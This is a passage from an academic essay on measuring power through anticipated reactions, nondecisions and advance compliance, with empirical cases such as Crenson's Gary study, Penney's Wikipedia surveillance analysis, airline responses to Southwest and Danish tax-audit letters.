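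The objection is right about exercising power, but Friedrich was interested in people who have power without exercising it. Gilabert's definition covers them, because it says that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The owner has this ability whether or not he uses it, since he could get the 75 stories into the paper by convincing the editor that he no longer minds them. Lukes (2021), in *Power A Radical View*, quotes the sociologist C. Wright Mills as saying that the failure of powerful people to act often matters more than the decisions they make. This is an assertion about elites rather than evidence, but it describes the owner well, because he does not do the one thing he could do to change the paper.

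A stronger version of the objection is that a wish is a state of mind and so cannot directly affect what happens in a newsroom. The model doesn't require it to, because W affects D only through E. If the owner changes his mind without giving any sign of it, the number of dropped stories stays the same. His wish has an effect only if the editor has learned of it from something, such as his politics, a remark at dinner or his treatment of her predecessor. Even then, the wish is only part of the cause, since it would change nothing if the owner had no means of acting on it, unless the editor complied out of fondness. Similarly, a resource in Dahl's sense, such as a president's veto, is inert only as long as nobody in Congress takes it into account.

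Some of the signs the editor learned from were the owner's acts, and others came from colleagues or other owners. By varying the wish, the investigator can study the combined effect of these signs without identifying each one.

### Effects that A did not intend or know about

Rainer Forst, whose account of power Gilabert examines, requires that A's effect on B correspond to A's intentions and not be "just a side effect". Nagel's definition has no such requirement. If the owner dislikes criticism and the editor knows it, the definition gives him power over what she prints, even if he never learns that the 75 stories existed and has no plan to influence the paper. To someone who thinks of power as carrying out one's will, this seems to mistake the effects of the owner's reputation for his power.

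Nagel's definition does exclude many side effects, because A's preference must concern the outcome itself. In Baldwin's example, the US Federal Reserve usually raises interest rates to affect the American economy, but doing so also affects economies around the world. If a rate rise lowers house prices in a distant country and the Federal Reserve had no preference about them, then on Nagel's definition it has influenced those prices without exercising power over them. Baldwin would count the effect as power, since he thinks a causal concept can cover unintended effects as long as analysts distinguish them from intended ones.

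Going back to M would not answer the objection either. Dahl pointed out that M is independent of A's intent. If a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son goes swimming because of the request, M records an effect that the father neither intended nor wanted. A wish-based measure at least compares the outcome with something A wants.

Requiring A to know about the effect would exclude many of the cases that led Friedrich to state his rule. The Liberal public could not have intended to stop an announcement that Grey never proposed to make in public, and very few of its members can have known that he was considering one. The same is true of a newspaper owner whose editor predicts his objections well, because she never brings him the stories he would have wanted to stop. Intention matters a great deal in deciding whom to blame. An owner who encourages frightening rumours about himself is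 more culpable than one who doesn't know his staff are afraid, even if each keeps 75 stories out of the paper. But an investigator can first establish how many stories the owner's wish kept out and then ask separately what he knew and intended.

A harder case for Nagel's definition involves no fear or hope. A host learns that a guest dislikes garlic and leaves it out of the meal, although the guest would have eaten it politely and thought no worse of him. The guest's preference caused the outcome, so by that definition the guest has power over the cooking. Some people will accept this as harmless, and others will think it stretches the word too far. Either way, Friedrich's rule does not apply, because the host was not adjusting to any reaction. The meal would change if the guest's wish changed, but not if the guest lost the ability to complain, leave early or decline the next invitation.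 To show that B is anticipating A's reaction, an investigator therefore needs evidence that B's conduct depends on A's capacity as well as on A's wish.

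## Telling advance compliance from agreement, luck and mistake

An investigator looking for anticipated reactions usually starts with something that did not happen, such as a story nobody printed or a law nobody proposed. B may have kept quiet out of fear of A, or because B agreed with A, had never thought about the matter, or was wrong about what A wants.

Even when B obeys an open order, the reason can be unclear. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) imagined an armed sentry who tells an approaching man in uniform to halt or be shot. If the man halts because he fears the gun, the sentry has power over him. But if he halts because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have halted for an unarmed one too, and in their view the sentry exerted no power. Imagining the sentry without his gun is the same test as imagining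 the newspaper owner without the ability to punish. When B complies in advance, A gives no order, so the investigator also has to show that B was thinking about A.

### Evidence for each explanation

A town councillor might never propose a limit on smoke from the local steel mill for several reasons. He may fear that the company would cut jobs in response. He may think the wages justify the smoke. He may never have realized that a council can regulate smoke. Or he may fear a company that would in fact accept a limit without complaint. The table shows how he would probably behave in each case if circumstances changed.

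| Reason for his silence | A friend raises the subject in private | The company announces that it does not mind a limit | The company openly loses the means to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified fear | Admits he wants a limit but proposes nothing | Proposes a limit | Proposes a limit |
| Agreement | Defends the smoke | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| Never thought of it | May propose a limit | Stays silent | Stays silent |
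| Mistaken fear | Admits he wants a limit but proposes nothing | Proposes a limit | Proposes a limit |

The councillor behaves the same way whether his fear of the company is justified or mistaken, because he believes the same things in both cases. To tell which it is, an investigator needs evidence about the company, such as internal memos on how it would respond to a smoke limit. Evidence about the councillor can settle the other cases. A draft ordinance in his desk would show that he had thought about the subject. If he votes to restrict smoke from bakeries and laundries, he probably has no general objection to regulating smoke.

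Bachrach and Baratz found evidence of this kind in Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town called Springdale. Its school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves. They knew that rural values prevailed, that the town decided every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Because the researchers knew about the grievances, they could rule out agreement and inattention as reasons for the administrators' silence. Bachrach and Baratz added that the town's leaders could and often did act against the administrators, whose fear of speaking up therefore looks justified.

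Interviews do not always reveal why B acted as he did, because B may not know. Bachrach and Baratz described an ambitious young man who gives in to his rich uncle on everything. He may admire wealthy men, or he may want the inheritance, and if his motives are mixed, he cannot honestly say which one decides his conduct. They argued that such cases can be studied without mind-reading, since courts regularly infer intent from behaviour. But courts usually make that inference from an act, while an investigator studying these cases often has only an omission to work from.

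Investigators also have to check who is anticipating whom, as Dahl found with his chameleon senator. Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of a president whose bills all pass because he submits only those that a majority in Congress will like.

### Nondecisions and the pluralist objection

The silence in Springdale was an example of what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making. They had introduced the idea in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), which criticized Dahl and other researchers for looking for power only where people make decisions. They argued that power has a second face, which limits decisions to "safe" issues. In the 1963 article, they said that this happens when a community's dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and instruments of force keep grievances from becoming issues that call for a decision. Nondecision-making differs from deciding not to act, because people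 may never have formally considered the grievance.

Bachrach and Baratz's definition of power does not fit anticipated reactions well. It requires A to communicate clearly what A expects of B, so a sentry has no power over a man who is deaf or knows no English. But nobody in Springdale had to tell the school administrators to keep quiet. To count their silence as an effect of power, Bachrach and Baratz would have to accept that B can learn what A expects without A communicating it.

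The critics of nondecisions are known as pluralists because they, like Dahl, thought that different groups held power over different issues. Nelson Polsby raised their best-known objection in 1963, which was that infinitely many things might have happened instead of any given event, and a researcher has to decide which matter. Polsby was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted but did not get. He rejected those that only an outside observer considered important, because such an observer could find whatever he was looking for.

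If people do not behave as a researcher's theory predicts they would when left to themselves, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong. Raymond Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), he added that nobody, including the scholars who introduced the concept of nondecisions, had done research explicitly on them. He blamed the concept, which he thought rested on unrealistic assumptions and required data that were hard or impossible to collect.

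The social theorist Steven Lukes replied in his book *Power* that the difficulty of showing that someone exercised power does not prove that nobody did. This is true, but the burden of proof remains on whoever claims to have found power. One way to meet it is to use Polsby's own criterion. He thought Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of capturing outcomes that people wanted and openly pursued. The Springdale administrators wanted changes they did not pursue, so their grievances meet Polsby's test of importance, but a researcher who studied only the town's decisions would miss them.

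### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson investigated why some American cities were slower than others to make a political issue of their dirty air. According to Lukes, Crenson first showed that pollution levels and the social characteristics of the population could not fully explain the differences. He then compared two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

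Gary was a one-company town with a strong party organization. US Steel had built it and was responsible for its prosperity. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party. Crenson argued that for a long time US Steel's reputation for power was enough to stop anyone in Gary from raising the issue of air pollution. When activists did raise it, the company avoided taking a position. One activist recalled that executives would nod, agree that it was terrible and then do nothing either way. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" he said. The issue eventually emerged largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act, and Crenson thought US Steel influenced even the content of the resulting ordinance without taking any action on it.

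Crenson then tested his explanation on interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and less likely still where industry was also silent on it. Strong parties also tended to keep the issue from becoming prominent, since clean air offers few of the specific benefits that party machines like to distribute. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to become prominent. Crenson's explanation was that the party wanted to bargain for industry's influence.

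Gary and East Chicago differed in both their industry and their parties, so comparing these two cities alone cannot show which difference caused the delay. The larger sample helps, but leaders may call an industry powerful partly because nobody has regulated it. Crenson also compared cities with different industries, so his evidence that US Steel's wishes made the difference is indirect. A wish-based measure would compare Gary under a US Steel that opposed smoke limits with Gary under one that did not care.

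Silence is harder to interpret when people may fear losing jobs. Lukes thought it reasonable to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that pollution control did not cause unemployment. The political theorist Keith Dowding doubted that this condition held in Gary, where citizens "may well have felt" that clean air would mean fewer jobs. Some may have preferred the jobs, in which case their silence was closer to agreement. But if they thought that US Steel would cut jobs because of a local ordinance, they were also anticipating its reaction. Dowding suggested that national pollution controls would remove the disadvantage to any one city. If Gary's leaders had favoured national controls while keeping quiet about local ones, that would be good evidence that they wanted cleaner air and feared the local consequences.

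Crenson's study answers Wolfinger's complaint that nobody had tried such research. It gives fairly good evidence that a dominant industry can delay an issue without fighting it, but weaker evidence about how much of Gary's thirteen-year delay came from fear of US Steel.

### Power through inaction

Crenson's explanation assumes that a company can have power over a city without doing anything. Lukes defended this assumption. He called Gary's silence a double non-event, because the company did not act and the issue did not appear. He argued that the company's inaction can still be a cause of the issue's absence if the investigator can say what the company might have done and what would have followed. For example, if US Steel had publicly supported a smoke limit, the city's politicians would have had less to fear from proposing one. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and LaDawn Haglund add that the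 omitted action must have been feasible and that the actor must be someone we could hold responsible for not taking it. Without such restrictions, everybody who failed to campaign for clean air in Gary would have had power over the city.

Lukes went further than Bachrach and Baratz by arguing that power can also shape what people want, so B may sincerely agree with A because of A's power. The councillor who thinks the town should accept smoke in return for wages may think so because he grew up hearing only the company's view. The rule of anticipated reactions does not cover his case, because he is not adjusting to anything he expects the company to do. Finding that B agrees with A therefore rules out fear as the reason for B's silence, but it does not rule out power.

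Lukes proposed judging whether an apparent consensus is genuine by looking at how people behave when power over them weakens or they get a chance to escape it. He cited the Czechs in 1968, when the communist government relaxed its controls, and the mass conversions of Indian Untouchables to religions that preached equality. He acknowledged that such evidence is never conclusive. A person who leaves at the first opportunity may have resented the system all along and kept quiet out of fear, or may have started to question it only when an alternative appeared.

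### Luck

A may also get what A wants because other people happen to want the same thing. Lukes and Haglund illustrate Barry's distinction between power and luck with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests are closer than Costa Rica's to those of the United States, Mexico is luckier, but that doesn't make it more powerful.

Barry's "luck" is too broad, because it covers whatever A gets without trying, and a feared party gets a great deal that way. At the newspaper, the word fits the 20 weak stories, but not the 75 that the editor drops because of what the owner wants.

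Dowding extended Barry's idea to what he called systematic luck, which some groups enjoy because of how society is structured. He thought capitalists benefit from it because competitive elections and short time horizons keep governments from moving to socialism. He proposed a test in which a group has power, rather than just luck, if it can respond when someone challenges its interests. The test gives useful evidence of capacity, but it does not show why politicians left a group alone, because a group that could respond may still owe most of its success to politicians who agree with it.

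Lukes and Haglund objected that "systematic luck" explains very little. They wanted to know what keeps a group's interests prevailing, and they thought the answer would often involve earlier uses of power. They pointed to Scandinavia, where different political choices produced a different distribution of income and welfare under capitalism. Dowding's own account allows for anticipated reactions. He says that business owners need not intervene partly because they are lucky and partly because politicians "may be afraid" that they will. An investigator still has to find out how much luck and fear each contribute.

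Barry thought that people could have power without acting. In *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002), he argued that if voters have power over politicians and consumers have power over producers, then capitalists have power over governments in the same sense. Dowding (2003) defended systematic luck as a better basis for empirical research. Barry replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003) that only an arbitrary restriction on the word "power" could exclude capitalists, and noted that Dowding accepted that voters have power over politicians.

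Dahl, a pluralist, argued in his New Haven study that voters influenced elected leaders indirectly, because the leaders thought ahead to the next election. Lukes replied that the same mechanism can stop politicians from raising proposals that an elite would dislike. A researcher who accepts anticipation as evidence of popular control cannot reject it in principle as evidence of control by the rich, although the evidence may be stronger in one case than in the other.

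Some researchers have tried to separate power from luck with data. In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) examined how close European Union laws came to what the European Parliament wanted, and whether this was due to the Parliament's power or to luck, meaning that other EU institutions held similar positions. Using several models of law-making, they concluded that the Parliament had been rather influential under the co-decision procedure and had also been lucky.

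### When B guesses wrong

Bachrach and Baratz suggested in a footnote that Friedrich's rule be supplemented with a "rule of misanticipated reactions". It covers cases where B grudgingly does what he thinks A wants, then discovers either that he misread A's preferences or that A never intended to punish him. Whether A has power in such cases depends on what B got wrong.

Suppose B yields to a wish that A does not have, as when the councillor drops his smoke limit because he fears a company that would have welcomed the limit. The argument against calling this power is that the outcome does not follow A's preferences and may even frustrate them. Lukes spoke of a successful exercise of power only when B's change of course corresponds to A's wishes.

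The counterargument is that the councillor's fear is still an effect of the company's position, since nobody would abandon a smoke limit for fear of a small shop. The company could also correct the mistake with one public statement, and it may be at fault for failing to find out that people were afraid of it. Lukes thought that someone could exercise power unknowingly if they could have discovered the effects of their conduct. These points make a reasonable case that the company has power over the town and some responsibility for the silence. But the silence is not an example of Friedrich's rule, since there was no reaction for the councillor to anticipate correctly.

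An empty threat is different, because A does want the action B takes. Suppose the company opposes the smoke limit but has signed a contract that prevents it from cutting jobs, and the councillor does not know this. For Bachrach and Baratz, a threat gives A power only if B is persuaded that it is not idle. Their summary definition requires compliance out of fear and does not separately test whether A could carry out the threat. On that view, the company has power over the councillor until he learns about the contract. Someone who equates power with real capacity would say that the company has none and only benefits from his ignorance.

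Both sides can agree that the company's wish affects the outcome as long as the councillor does not know about the contract. It seems best to say that the company has influence that depends on a false belief, and to report how easily the councillor could discover the truth.

### Anticipatory obedience

B's expectation can also change what A wants or is able to do. *On Tyranny Excerpt* (Snyder 2020), a chapter from a popular book by the historian Timothy Snyder, warns readers not to "obey in advance". Snyder argues that people under a new, more repressive government often guess what it will want and offer it unasked. A citizen who does this, he writes, "is teaching power what it can do". The rulers may not have known people would give way so easily, and once they find out, they can demand more.

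Snyder's main example is Austria in March 1938, when the Austrian chancellor gave in to Hitler's threat to annex the country. Local Nazis then seized Jews and forced them to scrub symbols of independent Austria off the streets, while neighbours who were not Nazis watched with amusement and joined in stealing Jewish property. In Snyder's account, the Nazi leadership learned from this what was possible. That August, Adolf Eichmann set up the Central Office for Jewish Emigration in Vienna, and in November the Nazis in Germany followed the Austrian example and organized the pogrom known as Kristallnacht.

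These events show that many Austrians persecuted Jews, or went along with it, without waiting for instructions from Berlin, but not that most of them were complying with anyone. People who watched with amusement may have shared the Nazis' hatred, and people who stole may have wanted the property. If so, the arrival of a friendly government removed a restraint, and what looks like obedience was closer to agreement or greed. A historian also cannot establish from the order of events that the leaders learned something in March that changed their plans for November. That would take evidence of what they had expected and intended before the annexation.

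Snyder also describes early anticipatory obedience as adapting "instinctively, without reflecting", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that people think ahead. Only thinking ahead matches Friedrich's mechanism. Snyder supports the claim about instinct with Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, in which most participants gave another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. But Milgram's participants were following an experimenter's instructions, so the experiments are evidence about obedience to orders, not about whether people guess what an authority wants.

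The expectation of punishment can plausibly make itself true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new government wants 1,000 local officials to stop hiring members of a disfavoured group but can dismiss at most 200 for refusing. Each official will refuse if the chance of dismissal is below one half. If all 1,000 refuse, each faces a chance of 0.2, so they all keep refusing. But if 750 comply in advance, the government can concentrate on the remaining 250, whose chance of dismissal rises to 0.8, and they comply too. Whether fear of this government is exaggerated therefore depends on whether officials expect one another to comply. So an investigator cannot always decide whether B overestimated A's capacity without knowing what other people in B's position were doing.

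In 2025 the Trump administration targeted American law firms whose work or staff had displeased the president. Several made deals promising free legal work for causes he supported. Skadden agreed in March to provide $100 million of it, before any executive order had named the firm. Other firms sued, and federal trial judges ruled in their favour. Later, some of the firms that had made deals found that the president wanted to use their free services more broadly than they had expected. This is roughly what Snyder would predict, though the president may have intended it from the beginning.

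The deals are public, but the private conversations that led to them mostly are not, so an outsider cannot tell whether a firm that settled early was guessing what the administration would do or had received a threat. The court victories do not show that the firms that settled were wrong to be afraid, since clients might have left before a judge could rule. Advance compliance would be hardest to find at firms the administration never mentioned, where a partner may have turned away a client who wanted to sue the government and said the firm was short of staff.

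## Finding evidence in reversals, sudden changes and randomised threats

A law firm turning away one client proves little, since the partner may really be short of staff. An investigator learns more when B's conduct changes as a threat appears, grows or fades, and learns the most when it is random who faces the threat. Such opportunities are rare, and often the only evidence is an occasional mistake by B and whatever B wrote down.

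### Reversals and paper trails

Friedrich's clue is the visible reversal. The investigator varies nothing and compares B's decision before A reacted with B's decision afterwards. A reversal is good evidence that A was able and willing to react in that case. To extend the conclusion to decisions that nobody reversed, the investigator has to assume that B had A in mind when making those too.

B's later decisions can make a reversal more informative. Suppose a ministry withdraws a regulation after a trade association objects. If over the following months it also softens three other drafts that the association would have disliked, and leaves its remaining drafts alone, its officials have probably learned from the defeat. The comparison is rough, because reversals do not happen at random. A contests the decisions that matter most to it, and B is most likely to misjudge A on an unfamiliar subject,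 so the decisions around a reversal may not resemble B's other decisions.

Drafts, memos and interviews can show how B adjusted to A. The investigator compares an early version of a decision with the final one and looks for a reason for the change, such as a margin note saying that a committee would never accept clause 4. This comparison assumes that the early version is what B would have done without thinking about A. But an experienced official may write even the first draft with the committee in mind, so the officials who anticipate best leave the fewest corrections. The stated reason may be false, because "the minister would never agree" is a convenient way to block a colleague's proposal. Fear may also go unrecorded, since few people who are afraid of their employer will say so in a memo.

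American courts have struggled with evidence of this kind in cases about chilling effects, in which people give up lawful activities because they fear how the government might respond. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), which concerned the army's collection of information on civilians, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective chill" was no substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it said that people who act on such fears inflict the resulting harm on themselves. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove on the difficulty. If courts believe everyone who says that surveillance silenced them, anyone can establish a chilling effect by claiming one, but if they demand proof of what people would otherwise have said, they will often be asking for the impossible.

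### A leak and a fall in readers

Penney counted readers to avoid relying on what people said. In June 2013, journalists began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), including a programme called PRISM. The surveillance was already going on, so the leak changed what the public believed about the agency but did little to change what the agency wanted or could do.

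He chose 48 articles on the English Wikipedia whose subjects matched terrorism keywords on a list that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. They included "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He assumed only that a nervous reader might avoid these subjects, not that readers knew about the list. Together the articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

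To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney had 415 people recruited online rate them. For one question, they rated how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people's online activities, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.62. Penney considered this noteworthy because the other questions produced lower ratings, but it is still below the scale's midpoint of 3. These answers suggest that some readers, though not most, would stay away.

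Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards. A comparison of averages cannot separate the effect of the leak from a decline that was happening anyway, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the leak and another to the months after it. The method, called segmented regression, uses an equation of this form:

views in month t = b0 + b1 × t + b2 × (1 after the leak, 0 before) + b3 × (months since the leak) + error

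Here b0 is the starting level of views, b1 is the monthly growth before the leak, b2 is the immediate jump or drop, and b3 is the change in monthly growth afterwards. The counterfactual is the pre-leak trend line continued past June 2013. This assumes that views would have stayed on that line without the leak.

The estimated drop was 995,085 views, over 30% of the May total. The article on Hamas strongly affected this result because its readership rose sharply during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and the trend went from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. Total views of the English Wikipedia also fell by 15% in June 2013. Penney subtracted this and attributed the remaining 10 percentage points to something specific to the sensitive articles.

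He also compared the 30 articles on the most sensitive subjects with articles that should not worry anyone. Views of the 30 fell by about 26%, compared with 2% for articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge". Views of articles on domestic security agencies fell by 19% in one version of the analysis and by 7% in another that corrected for similarity between successive months, but neither fall was statistically significant. The contrast supports Penney's explanation, but with only 32 months of data, reasonable changes in method can alter the results substantially.

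The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised the study's careful methods but pointed out that its data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That move could explain part of the downward trend after June 2013, especially as Penney's total for the whole site covered all platforms, but it is a poor explanation for a sudden drop in one month.

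The timing of the drop became an issue in court. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had sued the NSA, and Penney (2018) presented his analysis as evidence in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney*. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, responded as a statistician for the US Justice Department, which was defending the agency. He observed that views of the sensitive articles peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the leak. Penney's model allowed for only one break, in June, so it would attribute a change that had begun earlier to that month.

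Salzberg said the Boston Marathon bombings might explain the April peak. If they caused a burst of interest in terrorism that then faded, the line fitted to the earlier months would end too high, and the drop from it would look too large. He also objected that the comparison articles had not followed the same pattern as the sensitive ones before June 2013, so he saw little reason to expect them to do so afterwards. Data up to 2018, corrected for mobile readers, showed no long-term decline.

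Salzberg was arguing for one side and offered no estimate of his own, but his point about the timing is strong. The leak probably did put some readers off, though it is uncertain how many, and the evidence for a lasting effect is weak.

It is also unclear what the readers were anticipating. Penney knew of no evidence that the government had punished anyone for reading Wikipedia, and he thought a general fear of being labelled a criminal or deviant was a better explanation than fear of prosecution. The study suggests that people's beliefs about the government affect what they read. It cannot show that the government wanted people to stop reading these articles, or that it would have done anything to those who carried on.

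### Airlines and a rival that has not arrived

When a study relies on a single event, something else that happened at about the same time could always explain the result. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) uses hundreds of events over 12 years to examine how major American airlines responded to Southwest Airlines, a fast-growing competitor known to bring down fares on the routes it entered.

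Their design used the way Southwest expanded. In October 2006, for example, it began flying from Washington Dulles. It already served Cleveland, but at first it did not fly between the two cities. United and Continental, which did, could see that Southwest now had staff and gates at both ends of their route. In the data, Southwest had about a 0.25% chance of starting to fly a route in the next quarter if it served only one of the route's two airports, and an 18.5% chance if it served both. At the higher rate, its chance of entering within a year would be about 56%.

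Goolsbee and Syverson found 704 routes on which Southwest served both airports for a time without flying between them. (The Dulles case came too late for their data, which ran from 1993 to 2004.) They compared each established airline's fares on a threatened route with its fares on the same route two to three years before Southwest opened at the second airport, after allowing for changes in that airline's overall fares. They also examined 223 routes that Southwest began flying as soon as it opened at the second airport. Southwest had announced its entry on these routes in advance, so the other airlines had little hope of preventing it.

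| Stage | Fares on threatened routes, compared with baseline | Fares on routes with entry announced in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters before Southwest opens at the second airport | 13% lower | 6% lower |
| One quarter before | 13% lower | 6% lower |
| Southwest serves both airports but not the route | 17% lower | – |
| Three or more quarters later, still not flying the route | 24% lower | – |
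| Southwest starts flying the route | 21% lower | 18% lower |
| Three or more quarters after that | 29% lower | 32% lower |

More than half of Southwest's eventual effect on fares came before it flew any passengers on the route. A researcher who measured the change in fares from the quarter when Southwest reached the second airport until well after it entered the route would find a fall of about 15% and miss the earlier fall of 17%. Fares started to fall even before Southwest opened at the second airport, which makes sense because it typically announced a new airport about six months ahead.

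The design works only if nothing else was pushing down fares on the threatened routes. If Southwest had chosen airports where costs were falling, other airlines' fares would have dropped there anyway. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore looked at the same airlines' flights from the same airports to cities that Southwest did not serve. Allowing for those fares reduced the estimated fall from 17% to 15%, so airport costs explain little of it. Airlines also made no significant cuts on routes from nearby airports, such as Chicago O'Hare when Southwest threatened a route from Chicago Midway.

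The later figure of 24% is less reliable. Southwest may have delayed entering the routes where its competitors had cut fares the most, and those routes would then make up a growing share of the ones it had not yet entered. The paper points this out and does not rely on the continued decline.

Whether the fare cuts are an example of Friedrich's rule depends on their purpose. If the airlines hoped that low fares would persuade Southwest to stay away, they were anticipating a reaction to their own conduct, as the rule requires. If they expected Southwest to come whatever they did and wanted to win loyal customers first, they were only preparing for an event, as a shopkeeper does by ordering umbrellas before the rainy season. The routes where Southwest had already announced its entry help to separate these motives, since cutting fares to deter it made no sense there. Fares on those routes did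 not fall significantly before Southwest arrived, which suggests that the cuts on other routes were meant to deter it. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out equal cuts on both kinds of route, and the study stops short of a firm conclusion.

Even if the airlines cut fares to deter Southwest, they were not complying with its wishes in advance, since Southwest presumably did not want its competitors to become cheaper just before it arrived. The study clearly shows that a change in what A is able to do can change B's conduct before A does it. To show that B was doing what A wanted, a researcher would need to study a similar change in a case where A's wishes were known.

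### Letters to Danish taxpayers

Southwest chose its own airports, and Snowden chose when to leak his documents. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who faces a threat, so large groups with and without the threat should be alike on average in everything else. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed such an experiment on more than 40,000 tax filers in Denmark.

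In the first year, the authorities thoroughly audited the returns of half of them, chosen at random, and deliberately left the other half alone. The following year, they sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves. Some letters warned that an audit was certain, and others that half the people in the recipient's group would be audited. A further group received no letter. The researchers could then compare what these groups declared.

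People who received a letter declared more self-reported income, but the letters had no effect on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the authorities. Audits in the first year had the same two effects on what people declared in the second year.

Randomising the letters avoids most of the doubts raised about the Wikipedia study, because world events, seasons and changes in the economy affected people with and without letters alike. The researchers still have to assume that the letters worked by raising the expected chance of an audit. The letters might also have reminded people of a forgotten duty or a small job they had done for cash. Using two kinds of letter helps, because both would act as reminders but they state different odds of an audit.

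The absence of any effect on income reported by third parties is especially relevant to silent influence. People may have declared their wages because they were honest, or because they knew that the tax office already had the figure from their employer and that hiding it would be pointless. Kleven and colleagues favoured an explanation of the second kind, in which taxpayers weigh the chance of detection and find it very high for income that somebody else reports. If so, the letters had no effect on this income because the tax authority's influence over how people declared it was already nearly complete.

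If the letter counts as A's act, the experiment estimates Dahl's M about as well as anyone could. Like M, though, it leaves out what people who receive no letter already declare because they expect the tax office to check. An experiment closer to Friedrich's subject would vary what people learn about the authority from someone other than the authority itself. For instance, researchers could tell randomly chosen taxpayers the truth about how rarely the tax office audits people like them, then see whether they declare less.

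Most people and organisations with power would never allow an experiment like the Danish one. A tax office can justify choosing at random whom to audit because it cannot audit everyone, but a newspaper owner has no reason to let a researcher choose which editors to threaten.

### When the comparison group is also afraid

All of these comparisons need a group that the threat does not reach, or reaches less. Penney acknowledged that he had no true control group because online surveillance potentially affects everyone. He subtracted the 15% fall across the English Wikipedia from the 25% fall in sensitive articles, which left about 10 percentage points. That was right if the wider fall had nothing to do with the leak. But if some people reacted to the news by using Wikipedia less for every purpose, part of the 15% was also an effect of fear. If fear caused all of it, the full 25% should count.

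The airline study may have a similar problem. An airline that saw Southwest arrive in Washington might have worried about all its routes from there, including those to cities that Southwest did not yet serve. If it lowered those fares too, the correction from 17% to 15% removed some of the effect that Goolsbee and Syverson wanted to measure.

Fear that spreads to the comparison group usually makes influence look smaller than it is, but news of the threat can also make it look larger. If Danish taxpayers who received no letter heard about the letters from colleagues and concluded that the auditors would be busy with other people, they might declare less than usual. The gap between the groups would then exaggerate the effect of the letters.

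A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing a comparison group further from the threat, such as taxpayers in another town where nobody received a letter, but a more distant group is also likely to differ in other ways. Randomly choosing whole towns to receive letters deals with both difficulties if there are enough towns and news of the letters does not spread between them.

### When the threat ends and the behaviour continues

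People may keep complying after a threat has ended, out of habit or because they do not know it has ended. If a newspaper owner loses the power to dismiss his editor and the paper looks the same a year later, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the owner never influenced it.

Studies that follow a threat as it arrives, such as the airline study, avoid most of this difficulty. But the airline study provides little evidence about what happens when a threat recedes, because Southwest left only one airport during those 12 years, San Francisco in 2001. Fares that fall quickly when a competitor approaches may not rise as quickly when it goes away.

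In the Danish experiment, the first year's audits affected what people declared the following year. An audited taxpayer may have decided that another audit was more likely, or may have learned how to fill in the form correctly. Only the first explanation involves a response to what the authority might do next, but both would produce the same difference in declarations.

New arrivals can help to separate habit from fear. Suppose an owner has publicly and permanently given up the power to dismiss staff. An editor hired afterwards has never worked under that threat, so if she prints stories that colleagues hired before the change still drop, their caution is probably a habit from when he could dismiss them. But those colleagues may train her, and then she will learn their habits without learning the reason for them. Observing for longer also helps, although more other things will change in that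 time.

### A change in the threat and the whole threat

Even a study that avoids both problems measures only the effect of a change in the threat, which may be much smaller than the effect of the whole threat. When Southwest opened at the second airport on a route, the quarterly chance of its entering that route rose from about 0.25% to 18.5%, and the fall in fares was a response to that rise. The other airlines had known about Southwest for years, and the baseline already included anything they had done because it existed.

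The invented newspaper illustrates how much such a study would miss. Suppose the editor's expected chance of punishment falls from 0.75 to 0.25. A researcher who records what the editor prints before and after will correctly find that the change freed 50 stories. But the editor still drops 45 stories. Only 20 of these are weak, and she drops the other 25 out of fear. The study therefore misses 25 of the 75 stories that fear kept out of the paper at the start.

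Extrapolating from the 50 freed stories gives the right total here only because the example spreads the values of the good stories evenly. Lowering the chance by 0.5 freed 50 stories, so a researcher would infer that lowering it by the full 0.75 would free 75. Suppose instead that 40 of the 45 stories still dropped are weak and only 5 are good. The paper would have printed as many stories as in the original example, both before and after the chance was lowered, so the study would again find that 50 were freed. But the whole effect of fear would have been 55 stories.

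Extrapolation is even less accurate when fear suppresses every story. If the editor's expected chance of punishment falls from 0.95 to 0.85, she prints nothing new, because the expected penalty is still greater than the value of any story. A researcher who saw only this change would estimate the effect of fear at zero, even though it was suppressing all 80 good stories. The Danish wage-earners may have been in a similar position. A researcher has to know something about how the editor values the stories she has never printed to find out how many fear is still keeping out of the paper.

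## Estimating silent influence from models of strategic choice

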